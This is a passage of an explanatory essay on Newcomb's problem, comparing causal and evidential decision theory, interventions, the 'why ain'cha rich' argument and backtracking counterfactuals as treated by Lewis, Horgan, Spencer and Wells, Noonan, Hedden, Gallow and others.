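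The ranking's criteria do not include the direction of time. Past and future differ because a small miracle is enough to make a world depart from the actual one, while a perfect return takes an enormous miracle. Nixon's act leaves traces in fingerprints, memories, recordings and light, and a perfect return would have to erase each kind in a different way.

The same ranking favours the interventional answer about the one-boxer who has just found the million. In the closest world where she takes both boxes, everything matches until a moment before her choice, when a few neurons fire differently, so the million is still there. A world in which she has had a two-boxing disposition since last week would give up a week of exact match. (Whether it makes sense to rely on small miracles when the predictor works from deterministic laws is a further question.)

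Lewis's explanation may not succeed. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that, because of the physics of irreversible processes, the analysis fails in many ordinary cases to produce the asymmetry it was meant to explain. This would be less serious for two-boxers than for the analysis, since they could go back to the simpler rule that keeps the past fixed by definition. But they would then need another reason to think that decisions call for this rule.

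### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own version of CDT, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), has no counterfactual in the formula. It sums over dependency hypotheses K instead:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so an act can be strong evidence for one of these hypotheses without that evidence changing the act's expected utility.

How much this differs from Gibbard and Harper's rule depends on what one thinks about chance. They assume that, for each act, there is a fact about what would result. But it is doubtful that there is any fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. We can avoid the issue by using a dependency hypothesis on which a toss would only have had an even chance of heads. Newcomb's problem does not raise this difficulty, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed.

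Lewis believed that the versions of CDT at the time had more in common than they appeared to. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls admiring Lewis but finding this attitude "too ecumenical", and he published a paper in 1982 to show that the theories of Lewis and Howard Sobel differ in substance. All of these theories recommend taking both boxes.

### Conditioning on an act and conditioning on an intervention

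In the 1990s, Glymour and Meek brought causal graphs into the argument in *Conditioning and Intervening*, using the framework that Peter Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines had published in 1993. They concluded that much of the dispute between the two camps was misplaced. They argue that the disputes depend on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

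Adding a variable I to the running example shows the difference. I can be set to "off", "one box" or "both boxes". When I is off, the choice depends on the agent's disposition D in the usual way. At either of the other settings, the choice matches the setting, regardless of D. Nothing else in the model causes I.

If I is off and the agent takes one box, her choice is evidence of a one-boxing disposition, and the probability of the million is 0.99. If I is set to "one box", she also takes one box, but the setting carries no information about D, so the probability of the million stays at 0.5. EDT and CDT can both maximise conditional expected value and still disagree, because EDT conditions on the act and CDT conditions on an intervention that produces it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a person who makes a choice is intervening on it.

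In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) says that one lesson Glymour and Meek drew is that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, traces this approach, now called "interventionist decision theory", back to Glymour and Meek.

Vassend illustrates it with a medical case much like Nozick's story of the man choosing between scholarship and baseball. Suppose that smokers get cancer more often than other people, but only because a gene causes both smoking and cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking but decides by conditional probabilities alone will quit for no benefit. Intervening on smoking doesn't change her risk of cancer, so she may as well smoke.

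Defenders of EDT can answer this case, as Vassend explains, by conditioning on the gene as well as on the act, which removes the correlation between smoking and cancer. If the agent does not know whether she has the gene, she may be able to condition on something she can feel. The philosopher Ellery Eells suggested a craving, or "tickle", through which the gene leads to smoking.

The tactic works in only one version of the running example. In the choice-error model, agents sometimes act against their dispositions, so the probability of the million given a one-boxing disposition and a two-boxing act is defined, and it equals 1. In the predictor-error model, nobody with a one-boxing disposition takes both boxes, so calculating this conditional probability would require dividing by zero, and it is undefined. The intervention still gives 0.99, because it replaces the equation that tied the choice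 to the disposition.

### Why the interventional accuracies add up to one

The graph also limits how accurate a predictor can be under interventions. The argument takes four steps:

1. The intervention do(A) replaces the equation for the choice and leaves every other equation alone.
2. The prediction S depends on its own equation and the equations of its direct and indirect causes. If no chain of arrows leads from the choice to the prediction, the choice is not among those causes.
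3. The intervention therefore leaves the distribution of S unchanged: P(S1|do(A1)) = P(S1) and P(S2|do(A2)) = P(S2).
4. The predictor foresaw either one-boxing or two-boxing, so P(S1) + P(S2) = 1.

It follows that P(S1|do(A1)) + P(S2|do(A2)) = 1, so the two interventional accuracies cannot both be above one half. If one is 0.99, the other is 0.01. Wolpert and Benford's two-boxer faced a similar constraint on the conditional accuracies because she assumed statistical independence. A two-boxer who reasons with interventions does not need that assumption, so she can keep conditional accuracies of 0.99 for both acts.

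In the running example, P(S1) is 0.5 in both models, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 under an intervention and two-boxing $501,000, the same figures that dependency hypotheses gave. If one-boxing dispositions are rare, the accuracies become lopsided but still sum to one:

| Model | Share with a one-boxing disposition | P(S1\|do(A1)) | P(S2\|do(A2)) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
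| Either | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Predictor-error | 1 in 100 | 0.0198 | 0.9802 | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| Choice-error | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The share of one-boxers changes how much the agent should expect to win, but never which act is better.

All of these figures describe an agent before she acts. A counterfactual about someone who has already acted uses more information. Return to the even split of dispositions, and take an agent who has chosen only the opaque box but has not yet opened it. Following Pearl's three steps, she first updates on what she did, which raises the probability of the million to 0.99. She then sets her choice to two-boxing and recalculates the payoff with the prediction unchanged:

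- What she can expect from the box she took: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- What she could have expected from both boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

Two-boxing is again $1,000 better. An agent who took both boxes expects $11,000, and would have expected $10,000 if she had taken only one. Both models give the same results.

Oddly, these counterfactuals imply that a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 about what people do would have been wrong 99 times in 100 if they had done the opposite. If the one-boxer had taken both boxes, the prediction would have been wrong with probability 0.99, and likewise if the two-boxer had taken only one.

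To a one-boxer, this seems to discard the stipulated accuracy, because the calculation treats a superb predictor as no better than a coin toss before the choice and as almost always wrong afterwards. Two-boxers reply that they have kept the stipulation, which concerns the choices people actually make. It is why the one-boxer should expect the million when she opens the box, and it provides the 0.99 in her counterfactual. Similarly, a good barometer forecasts storms reliably, but if someone pushes its needle to "stormy" on a fine day, the reading is wrong and no storm follows. This doesn't make the barometer unreliable, because its accuracy was never supposed to extend to readings set by hand.

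The reply seems correct about what the usual story stipulates, but the sum-to-one result implies that a storyteller cannot stipulate high interventional accuracy for both acts and also deny that the choice influences the prediction. Suppose the predictor would be right 99 per cent of the time *whichever act an intervention produced*. The two interventional accuracies would then sum to 1.98, so some chain of arrows would have to lead from the choice to the prediction, and CDT would recommend taking one box. A crystal ball that really showed the future might work this way, and Hitchcock extends the graphical method to crystal balls and time travellers.

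The barometer analogy leaves open whether a predicted choice can be an intervention. Someone who moves the needle by hand acts from outside the weather system, whereas the agent's deliberation is part of what the predictor studied. If her decision is just one more of the actual choices that the 99 per cent accuracy figure describes, she has no way to intervene from outside. This objection does not affect the arithmetic.

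### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also object that if two-boxing were the rational choice, two-boxers should not end up with less money. In the running example, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich, because when they chose, there was no million for them to take. The riches, he writes, "were reserved for the irrational". He borrows Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis would rather say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally.

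Spencer and Wells make the same point by picturing each choice in a room that contains only the agent and the boxes. One-boxers almost always choose in rooms with more than a million dollars in them, and two-boxers almost always choose in rooms with $1,000. One-boxers do better because they start with better rooms. Sorting a thousand agents from the running example by room shows how large this effect is:

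| | Average winnings of one-boxers | Average winnings of two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with the million | $1,000,000 (495 agents) | $1,001,000 (5 agents) |
| Rooms without it | $0 (5 agents) | $1,000 (495 agents) |
| All rooms | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers win more in each kind of room. They fall $979,000 behind overall only because so few of them are in the rich rooms.

This will probably not persuade a one-boxer, since she took one box in order to learn that she was in a rich room. *Riches and Rationality* imagines the exchange between two game-show contestants, Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe protests that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her, but Erica is unmoved. Chloe then brings up an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. An agent who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from her choice,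 so under EDT she should take both boxes. But the people who find the million are those whom the predictor expected to leave the $1,000 behind, so followers of EDT end up poor in that game. They too will want to say that the winners were lucky in what they were offered.

Lewis did not claim victory. He asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. His argument is to imagine that the predictor changes sides and now leaves the million only when it foresees a choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. The agent knows this policy and trusts the forecast. There are three possibilities:

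- EDT favours two-boxing. One-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. But in that case EDT favours one-boxing.
- EDT favours one-boxing. Two-boxing is then irrational, so the million goes to two-boxers. But in that case EDT favours two-boxing.
- EDT ranks the acts equally. Neither is irrational, so the million is never there. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, and the acts are not equal.

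No predictor could carry out this policy, because every possibility contradicts itself. An act becomes rational by EDT's standard once the agent expects it to come with a large enough pre-reward. Someone suggested to Lewis that the first possibility might be consistent if the agent is already certain to do whatever EDT favours, because the probability of the million given one-boxing would then be undefined. Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating cannot be certain what she will do.

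A follower of EDT can therefore end up worse off only unexpectedly, while a follower of CDT enters Newcomb's problem knowing that she will probably leave with $1,000. One-boxers can consistently count this against CDT, and two-boxers can consistently treat it as a fact about the predictor. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate. Both sides accept the average payoffs but already disagree about whether they measure good choosing.

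### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

Spencer and Wells look for an argument that doesn't rely on either side's notion of expected value. The usual candidate is *causal dominance*, which applies the dominance principle only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, think causal dominance is false, though many decision theorists regard it as beyond question.

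In their counterexample, a predictor called the Semi-Frustrater puts $100 in either a white box or a black box and leaves the other empty. The agent presses a white or black button, with either hand, and gets the contents of the box of that colour. Pressing with her right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't choose. Because it scans only half of her brain, it is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones.

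Pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the $100 is, so each left-handed press is causally dominated. But people who use their right hand get the $100 one time in ten and average $15, while people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent presses with her left hand.

Spencer and Wells do not think this is a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the dominated act also has the better record there. They point to two differences. First, every agent in the button game chooses in a room that contains exactly $105, so agents who use their right hand do not do worse because less money is available to them. Second, they cannot knowingly follow CDT's advice. Suppose an agent decides to press the white button with her right hand. She is then 90 per cent confident that the money is in the black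 box, which makes the black button look better. If she switches to the black button, the white one looks better. In Newcomb's problem the advice is stable, because an agent who has decided to take both boxes still knows that both boxes contain more money than one.

Their replacement argument uses this stability. The *actual value* of an act is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent performed it. Agents often do not know which act has the highest actual value, and then they have to manage with probabilities. Sometimes, though, an agent can know which act it is and would still know it after deciding to perform that act. Spencer and Wells say that she has *stable access* to actual value. The argument is then:

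1. If an agent has this stable knowledge that one act has the highest actual value, rationality requires her to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, an agent has this stable knowledge about taking both boxes.
3. Rationality therefore requires her to take both boxes.

She does not need to know whether she will get $1,000 or $1,001,000, only that two-boxing pays more than one-boxing would. The button game is not a counterexample to the first premise, because nobody in it has stable knowledge of which act is best.

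Spencer and Wells think a one-boxer's best hope is to deny that actual value makes a choice objectively right. They credit Arif Ahmed, himself a one-boxer, with the most promising substitute, which ranks acts by the value the agent would expect if she knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. Her choice does give evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so those are excluded and one-boxing ranks higher.

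Spencer and Wells test Ahmed's substitute on a related game. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor puts $100 in whichever box it expects her not to take, or $50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Objectively, it seems, she ought to take box A, even though she cannot know this. Her choice is evidence about where the money is, so Ahmed's substitute leaves out the money's location and implies that she ought to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells find this very hard to believe.

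They also describe their second premise as uncontroversial, but it can be disputed. Actual value depends on what *would* result from an act, and they define this with a counterfactual that does not backtrack. If the counterfactual is allowed to backtrack, a one-boxer who has just found the million can say that she would have had only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes, because the predictor would have predicted it. One-boxing then had the higher actual value, and the argument fails at its second premise.

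## One-boxing: counterfactuals that backtrack

Two-boxing rests on the claim that the opaque box would have the same contents whichever act the agent chose. A one-boxer can deny this and say that if she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left out the million. English allows this backtracking reading, but she also needs a reason to base her choice on it. Lewis granted that some contexts call for backtracking, though Craig reports that Lewis didn't count Newcomb's problem among them. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued that the problem does call for it.

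### Horgan's argument from near-certainty

Horgan starts from Lewis's own view that similarity between possible worlds is vague, so people can weigh it in more than one way. Suppose an agent is going to take only one box, and that box is full. On the standard resolution, the closest world in which she takes both boxes has the same past as the actual world, so the predictor is wrong. On the backtracking resolution, the predictor is still right in the closest such world, so the past differs slightly and the box is empty.

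As Craig presents it, the argument for the backtracking resolution then goes as follows:

1. The agent is nearly certain that the prediction, whatever it is, is correct.
2. Her confidence does not rest on any view about which act she will perform.
3. She is therefore nearly certain that the actual world is not one in which the predictor errs, and she should ignore such worlds when she decides.
4. The standard resolution always brings in a world of this kind. If the box is full, it is the world where she takes both boxes, and if the box is empty, it is the world where she takes one. The backtracking resolution compares two worlds in which the predictor is right.
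5. She should therefore use the backtracking resolution for this decision. One box would get her $1,000,000 and both boxes would get her $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper's formula can be used with either resolution. In the running example, if the predictor's correctness is held fixed, "if I took one box, the million would be there" has probability 0.99 and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" has probability 0.01, instead of 0.5 each. The formula then recommends taking one box.

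Levi objected that Horgan had confused the reliability of a forecast with conditional accuracy. Horgan conceded that the usual story guarantees only reliable forecasts, so he stipulated that conditional accuracy is high for both acts and that the agent knows this. Campbell complained that a problem with so much stipulated can no longer test a decision rule. Craig replied that Nozick had already included this stipulation. Two-boxers also accept these conditional probabilities, so the stipulation doesn't favour either resolution.

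Ellery Eells thought Horgan's argument circular. If step 2 means that the predictor would be right whatever the agent did, only someone who already backtracks can accept it. Horgan answered that he meant independence from the agent's *beliefs* about what she will do. Before she has any idea what she will choose, she can infer from the predictor's record that the prediction will probably match her choice. That inference involves no counterfactual, so his answer seems to meet the charge.

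Step 3 is harder to defend. Any comparison of two acts involves at least one non-actual world, because the agent performs only one of them. Someone who is sure she will take one box is also sure that she is not in the backtracker's world where she takes both and finds the opaque box empty. So a world can't be irrelevant just because it is unlikely to be actual. Horgan needs a narrower rule, on which a world is irrelevant if it would be unlikely *even given the act performed in it*. That is close to EDT's standard, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept it.

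### Why Horgan called it a stalemate

By 1985 Horgan had reluctantly concluded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". He had wanted a reason for choosing a resolution, one that did not itself rely on counterfactuals, and he thought only one-boxers had such a reason. Eells proposed that every difference between the closest world and the actual one must be a causal result of the act, which rules out an earlier change in the prediction. Horgan thought this merely restated the two-boxer's resolution. But he came to accept that a two-boxer doesn't need an outside justification. She can say that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, and that this comparison is what matters. Her reason for using the standard resolution is then the same as her reason for taking both boxes, and her position is consistent.

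Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. Since the two sides disagree about how to read counterfactuals, he argues, neither should use counterfactuals to justify its reading. He finds support in Horgan's version of the problem in which taking both boxes leads to the agent's death. The higher stakes don't settle the dispute. If death depends on the prediction, the two-boxer can reply, as she does about riches, that some players were doomed before they chose. If death depends on the choice itself, CDT also recommends against taking both boxes.

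The same deadlock appears when Horgan replaces counterfactuals with power. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) quotes two arguments from his *Essays on Paradoxes*. Both suppose a perfect predictor and an agent who should consider only outcomes she has the power to achieve. The two-boxer reasons that the contents are settled, so whichever outcomes are in her power, taking both boxes gives the better one. The one-boxer reasons that she cannot falsify the prediction, so the only outcomes in her power are $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both. Each argument uses "power" in a sense that already favours its conclusion.

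Horgan's last defence of one-boxing drops counterfactuals. It relies on *act-independent knowledge*, which does not depend on any evidence about which act the agent will perform. He argues that if she knows in this way that the prediction will very probably match her act, she may disregard the cases where it doesn't. He could not show that she *must* disregard them, and he called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason".

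The blogger denies that anyone could know that a prediction will match an act. The blogger argues that this would require knowing both the prediction and the act, or knowing of a mechanism that links them, and that a mechanism that leaves the agent free to deliberate cannot guarantee a match. This requirement seems too demanding. If many people have studied the same payoffs, deliberated freely and then done what the predictor expected, that record is evidence that an agent's choice will match the prediction, and she can have this evidence without knowing either one.

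### Coherence and the golf swing

Viger and colleagues offer an explanation, missing from Horgan's argument, of why the predictor would have been right if the agent had chosen differently. They set aside predictors who have merely been lucky, since luck is no guide to the next case. Any other successful predictor must be picking up signs of a causal process that begins before the boxes are filled and ends in the choice. Viger and colleagues also hold that a decision is rational only if it fits with the person's other beliefs, desires and reasons. So if a rational player chose one box and won the million, her reasons would have had to be different for her to have taken both. That difference would already have been present at her interview with the predictor, who would have noticed it, and she would have won only $1,000.

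Viger and colleagues compare the decision in Newcomb's problem to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, so it can't affect the shot. A golfer with an injured shoulder might therefore reason by dominance. If she has hit the ball well, stopping her swing saves her shoulder, and if she has hit it badly, following through won't help. So she plans to stop on contact, and hits one bad shot after another. Her mistake is to treat the end of a single movement as a separate choice. They think two-boxers make the same mistake about a decision process that runs from the interview to the choice.

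However, the golfer's plan exists before she hits the ball and makes her hit it badly. A two-boxer can agree that someone who has yet to meet the predictor should become a firm one-boxer if she can. The disagreement is about someone whose boxes are already full or empty, and Viger and colleagues accept that her final choice does not put the million there. Their other comparison has a similar flaw. They imagine that lifting the lid on the $1,000 opens a trapdoor 99 per cent of the time, and the million falls through it. Few people would lift that lid, but lifting it *causes* the loss, so CDT also recommends leaving it shut.

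Viger and colleagues also raise a dilemma for Lewis, which they credit to Horgan. Suppose a small miracle makes a one-boxer take both boxes. If the miracle also changes the prediction, the opaque box is empty. If it doesn't, the predictor is wrong, contrary to its stipulated success. They add that switching at the last second would be irrational because it would clash with the player's whole psychological history.

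Lewis can accept that the predictor would be wrong, since 99 per cent accuracy allows for errors. The regularity behind that accuracy also supports only some counterfactuals. In the choice-error model, the equation S := D implies that a different disposition would have led to a different prediction, but it implies nothing about a case in which only the choice is different. A late change of mind also need not be irrational, since a player might first think of the dominance argument while looking at the boxes. Viger and colleagues reply that even late changes of heart leave earlier signs. That may be true of nearly everyone who actually changes their mind, but the two-boxer's counterfactual is about a change with no earlier signs.

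Even if the backtracking counterfactual is true, coherence alone does not show which act is rational, since someone who has always favoured two-boxing and takes both boxes is also coherent. To reach one-boxing, Viger and colleagues add the premise that a rational person does whatever will reliably get her the most money. Two-boxers dispute this premise when the reliability does not come from the act's effects. Viger and colleagues agree with two-boxers that a friend who stands in for a sick contestant should take both boxes, because the predictor never interviewed the friend. A two-boxer will ask why the contestant should choose differently if she recovers in time to face the same boxes.

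Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, defends backtracking counterfactuals by appealing to possible worlds instead of psychology. He asks how the agent could trust the predictor in the actual world if she thought it often went wrong in very similar worlds. He concludes that it is right in the vast majority of nearby worlds, and for simplicity supposes that it is right in all of them. The million is then there in the closest world where she takes one box but not in the closest world where she takes both, so Gibbard and Harper's formula, which was designed to support two-boxing, recommends taking one box.

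The result depends on the step from the vast majority of nearby worlds to all of them. In the running example, the predictor is right about 990 agents in every thousand. It can still be wrong in the *closest* world where a particular one-boxer takes both boxes, and by Lewis's ranking it is. Dorst can exclude that world only by treating worlds where the predictor errs as distant, as Horgan's backtracking resolution does.

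### Noonan's objection to comparative aims

Harold Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, thinks that English often allows backtracking counterfactuals. If a man is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, we can say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But Noonan's argument doesn't depend on such counterfactuals being true. He lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate their own reading, and argues that a counterfactual read that way cannot by itself justify a choice.

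Noonan relies on a principle he calls RATGEN, which concerns aims that can only be described with a counterfactual, such as "to get more than I would have got otherwise". According to RATGEN, such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces a plain aim that needs no counterfactual. Noonan imagines a negotiator who cares only about doing better than his rival would have done in his place. The negotiator can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort or $3 million dishonestly, and he thinks his rival would have made $1 million. His comparative aim therefore produces the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million.

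Now consider someone who has decided to take both boxes but has not yet done so:

1. She expects to get $1,000. But she cannot deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because the evidence says that she will get a million.
2. The aim of getting more than nothing therefore gives her no reason to prefer two boxes to one.
3. Her remaining aim is to get more than she would by taking one box. Since she now believes that the opaque box is empty, the only plain aim this produces is to get more than nothing, which does not favour two-boxing.
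4. By RATGEN, she cannot justify taking both boxes.

A committed one-boxer does have a suitable plain aim. She wants a million dollars and does not expect to get it by taking both boxes.

The objection that a true backtracking counterfactual need not guide action does not affect Noonan, who says the same of the two-boxer's counterfactual. Michael Dummett made a similar point earlier, in a passage that Viger and colleagues quote. After taking one box, Dummett might correctly say that he would have got more by taking both, but he regards this as a remark about how we use counterfactuals. He thinks he would be a fool, before choosing, to ignore the high probability that taking both will get him only the smaller sum.

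One problem with RATGEN is that its verdict seems to depend on what the smaller prize is. If we replace the $1,000 with a letter from the agent's late grandmother, worth about $1,000 to her but impossible to buy, she now aims to have the letter and can get it only by taking both boxes. Noonan grants that someone might want to take all the money for its own sake, and he excludes this by stipulating that financial gain is the only aim. But swapping $1,000 for a letter of equal value shouldn't change which act is rational. He could reply that the letter is not worth a near-certain million. But he would then be treating two-boxing as giving up the million because of the conditional probabilities, and so relying on EDT's standard instead of RATGEN.

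### Accepting the backtracker and taking both boxes

People usually assume that the case for one-boxing succeeds if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice. But according to Carlson's *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998), John Martin Fischer claims that a two-boxer can accept these backtracking counterfactuals and keep the dominance argument. Viger and colleagues report that Fischer defended this claim again in 2001, arguing that the actual past constrains our free choices.

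Applied to the boxes, this would mean that an agent can choose only among ways of continuing her actual past. Dominance still favours taking both boxes, whether that past includes a full box or an empty one. A backtracking counterfactual describes what would have happened earlier if she were going to choose differently, but she can't choose a different past. She can therefore accept the counterfactual as true and ignore it when deciding.

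Carlson calls Fischer's argument ingenious but rejects it. Viger and colleagues also reject it. They think it still requires the choice to be independent of the prediction, and they deny that a rational person's choice can be independent of it.

Combining the two claims creates a problem. An agent with a full box must say that she is able to take both boxes with the million still there, and also that if she took both, the million would not be there. These statements are consistent, since people are able to do many things in ways they would not in fact do them. But her argument for two-boxing relies on getting $1,001,000, and by her own account she would not get that sum if she took both boxes.

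A two-boxer can avoid this by saying that a backtracker, even if true, is the wrong kind of counterfactual for making decisions. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) draw a distinction of this sort in response to cases involving deterministic laws. They keep counterfactuals central to deliberation but count only some of them as relevant to it.

### Should decisions follow causes or counterfactuals?

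In "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023), Brian Hedden argues that a theory based on counterfactuals is better than one based on causation. He therefore rejects drawing the distinction by counting only what an act causes. Suppose you want a window broken and someone else has just thrown a rock at it. If you throw one too, which takes some effort, yours will knock theirs aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break anyway, so you have no reason to throw.

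Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, agrees about the rock but thinks Hedden has misdescribed his opponents. *Token causation* is the relation between your throw and the window's breaking, and it matters for deciding who should pay for the glass. *Causal influence* concerns whether your choice makes a difference to whether the window breaks, and here it doesn't. Gallow argues that CDT has always been about influence. He finds that the theory's founders, including Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, all proposed or accepted a version stated in counterfactuals.

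In another of Hedden's cases, something you value depends on an act without being its effect. Dinner is already cooked, and you can go for a walk before it or stay at home. You want a walk, and you want cake for dessert. A walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT would ignore its value. Gallow points out that Lewis's formula assigns values to combinations of an act and a state, so it includes the value of the walk. If a walk and cake are worth 2 units each, and the chance of cake is one half, going out is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying in is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

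An example of Dorst's looks more helpful to one-boxers, because in it a fact about the past depends counterfactually on a present choice. Suppose that today is his only chance to visit the zoo. If he goes, then a year ago he was one year away from going, and if he stays at home, he wasn't. Yet he can't cause anything to have happened last year. Dorst concludes that counterfactuals are too coarse to define causal independence, so anyone attracted to CDT must either stop defining it through counterfactuals or accept a theory much closer to EDT.

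Now suppose he wins $100 if, a year ago, he was one year away from visiting the zoo. He clearly has a reason to go, even though going would not cause the fact that wins the prize. Although this seems to support counterfactual dependence over causation, the fact about last year is just a roundabout description of today's visit, so the prize is in effect for going. The money in Newcomb's opaque box is separate from today's choice, so the zoo case is more like Hedden's walk than Newcomb's problem.

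Craig thinks a divine predictor would close this gap. He holds that God's foreknowledge depends on the choice in the way that a statement's truth depends on the fact that makes it true, and that this dependence is not causal. The backtracking counterfactuals would then be true without backward causation. A predictor that works from brain scans has no such connection to the choice.

Gallow accepts that when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, many people can hear both "if you had taken one box, you would have got the million" and "if you had taken one box, you would have got nothing" as true. CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences. Lewis relied on the standard English reading to hold these things fixed, whereas Brian Skyrms and the interventionists stipulate that they are.

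Stipulating a reading of the counterfactual seems better than relying on ordinary English. If a theory followed ordinary usage, a conversation that encouraged backtracking could change what a person ought to do without changing the boxes or her beliefs about them. A one-boxer can stipulate a reading too, but she then has to defend it as a guide to choice, which she can't do by showing that it is good English.

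### How the backtracking view differs from EDT

In the running example, Horgan's resolution and EDT assign the same values to both acts, but for different reasons. EDT uses only conditional probabilities, so its followers can agree that they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes, but they do not think this matters. A one-boxer who relies on backtracking must deny that they would have had the extra $1,000. Viger and colleagues take the predictor's record as a sign of a causal link between the player's psychology and the money. They think this link makes one-boxing rational, and they say that they are not defending a theory based on evidence.

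The two views can also differ about what to do. If the predictor is right only 60 per cent of the time, one-boxing is still rational under EDT, because its expected value is $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both boxes. Horgan's argument doesn't support one-boxing in this case, because the agent is not nearly certain that the prediction is right and would need some other reason to ignore the worlds where it is wrong.

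Even without backtracking, the probabilities of counterfactuals can come to match EDT's. Once an agent has taken one box, the interventional probability of "if I took one box, the million would be there" rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this kind of collapse is a problem for the whole debate between CDT and EDT. The probabilities match only for the act the agent chose. After she takes one box, the interventional probability that the million would have been there if she had taken both is also 0.99, whereas EDT used 0.01 to evaluate two-boxing.

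Backtracking and EDT differ most when someone can see the money. George Schlesinger used Nozick's friend, who sees the boxes' contents through glass, to argue that one-boxing is self-contradictory. He reasoned that a well-informed friend recommends whatever is in your interest, and this friend would recommend both boxes, so if you defend one-boxing, you must say that it is not in your interest to do what is in your interest. Craig answers that the friend is assuming the standard resolution. If she understood the game, she would be glad on seeing the million that you were about to take one box, and sorry on seeing an empty box that you were about to take both. She would not hope for either choice, because she would already know from the contents what you were going to do.

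Gibbard and Harper let the player look into the opaque box before she decides. If she sees the million, then under both EDT and CDT she should take the extra $1,000, as in Chloe's game with two transparent boxes. Craig, who makes God the predictor, holds that a player who has resolved to take one box should leave the $1,000. If she took both, he says, the million she had seen would turn out to be a hallucination or otherwise unreal.

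Viger and colleagues argue instead that this game does not fit the stipulated accuracy. A player who can look might defy the predictor by taking both boxes if she sees the million and only the opaque box if she sees it is empty. The predictor would then be wrong whatever it predicted. But this is a problem only if such players are common. When Viger and colleagues limit the number of defiant players to keep the predictor's success rate high, they still favour one-boxing, because they evaluate the player's whole strategy and not just her choice after looking. That may be a good reason to commit to one-boxing before the game, but it gives someone who can already see the million no reason to doubt that it would still be there if she also took the $1,000.

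## Backtracking inside a causal model, and how people use it

In the bus example, the backtracking answer depended on how much of the change came from the snow and how much from the driver. Similarly, a one-boxer who says that the predictor would have foreseen a different choice has to say what would have been different beforehand, and how likely each possibility is. Causal models can express backtracking as exactly as they express interventions, if someone first specifies which earlier conditions change most easily.

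### Fixed equations, altered error terms

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use two copies of a causal model, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world. Both copies have the same equations, but their error terms may differ, with values u in the actual world and u* in the counterfactual one. The modeller chooses a distribution P_B(u*|u), which gives the probability of each u* given u. A high probability means that the counterfactual world counts as close to the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the most likely u* should normally be u itself, and that each error term's counterfactual value should depend only on its own actual value.

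The answer to a counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. List the pairs (u, u*) and weight each by P(u) × P_B(u*|u). Keep the pairs in which u fits what actually happened and u* fits the supposition.
2. Add up the weights for each u*, which leaves a distribution over the altered error terms alone.
3. Run the unchanged equations with the altered error terms.

If each altered error term in the bus example follows a normal distribution centred on its actual value, the passenger's expected delay is 3 + r/(1 + r) minutes, where r is the variance for the snow divided by the variance for the driver. This formula gives the three earlier answers: 3.5 when snow and driver change equally easily (r = 1), close to 3 when the snow hardly ever changes, and close to 4 when the driver hardly ever changes.

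In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston published a theory that needs no probabilities. On his account, a counterfactual is true if it holds in every world that obeys the causal laws and otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe this as minimising the number of altered error terms, and can reproduce it with a suitable measure of distance.

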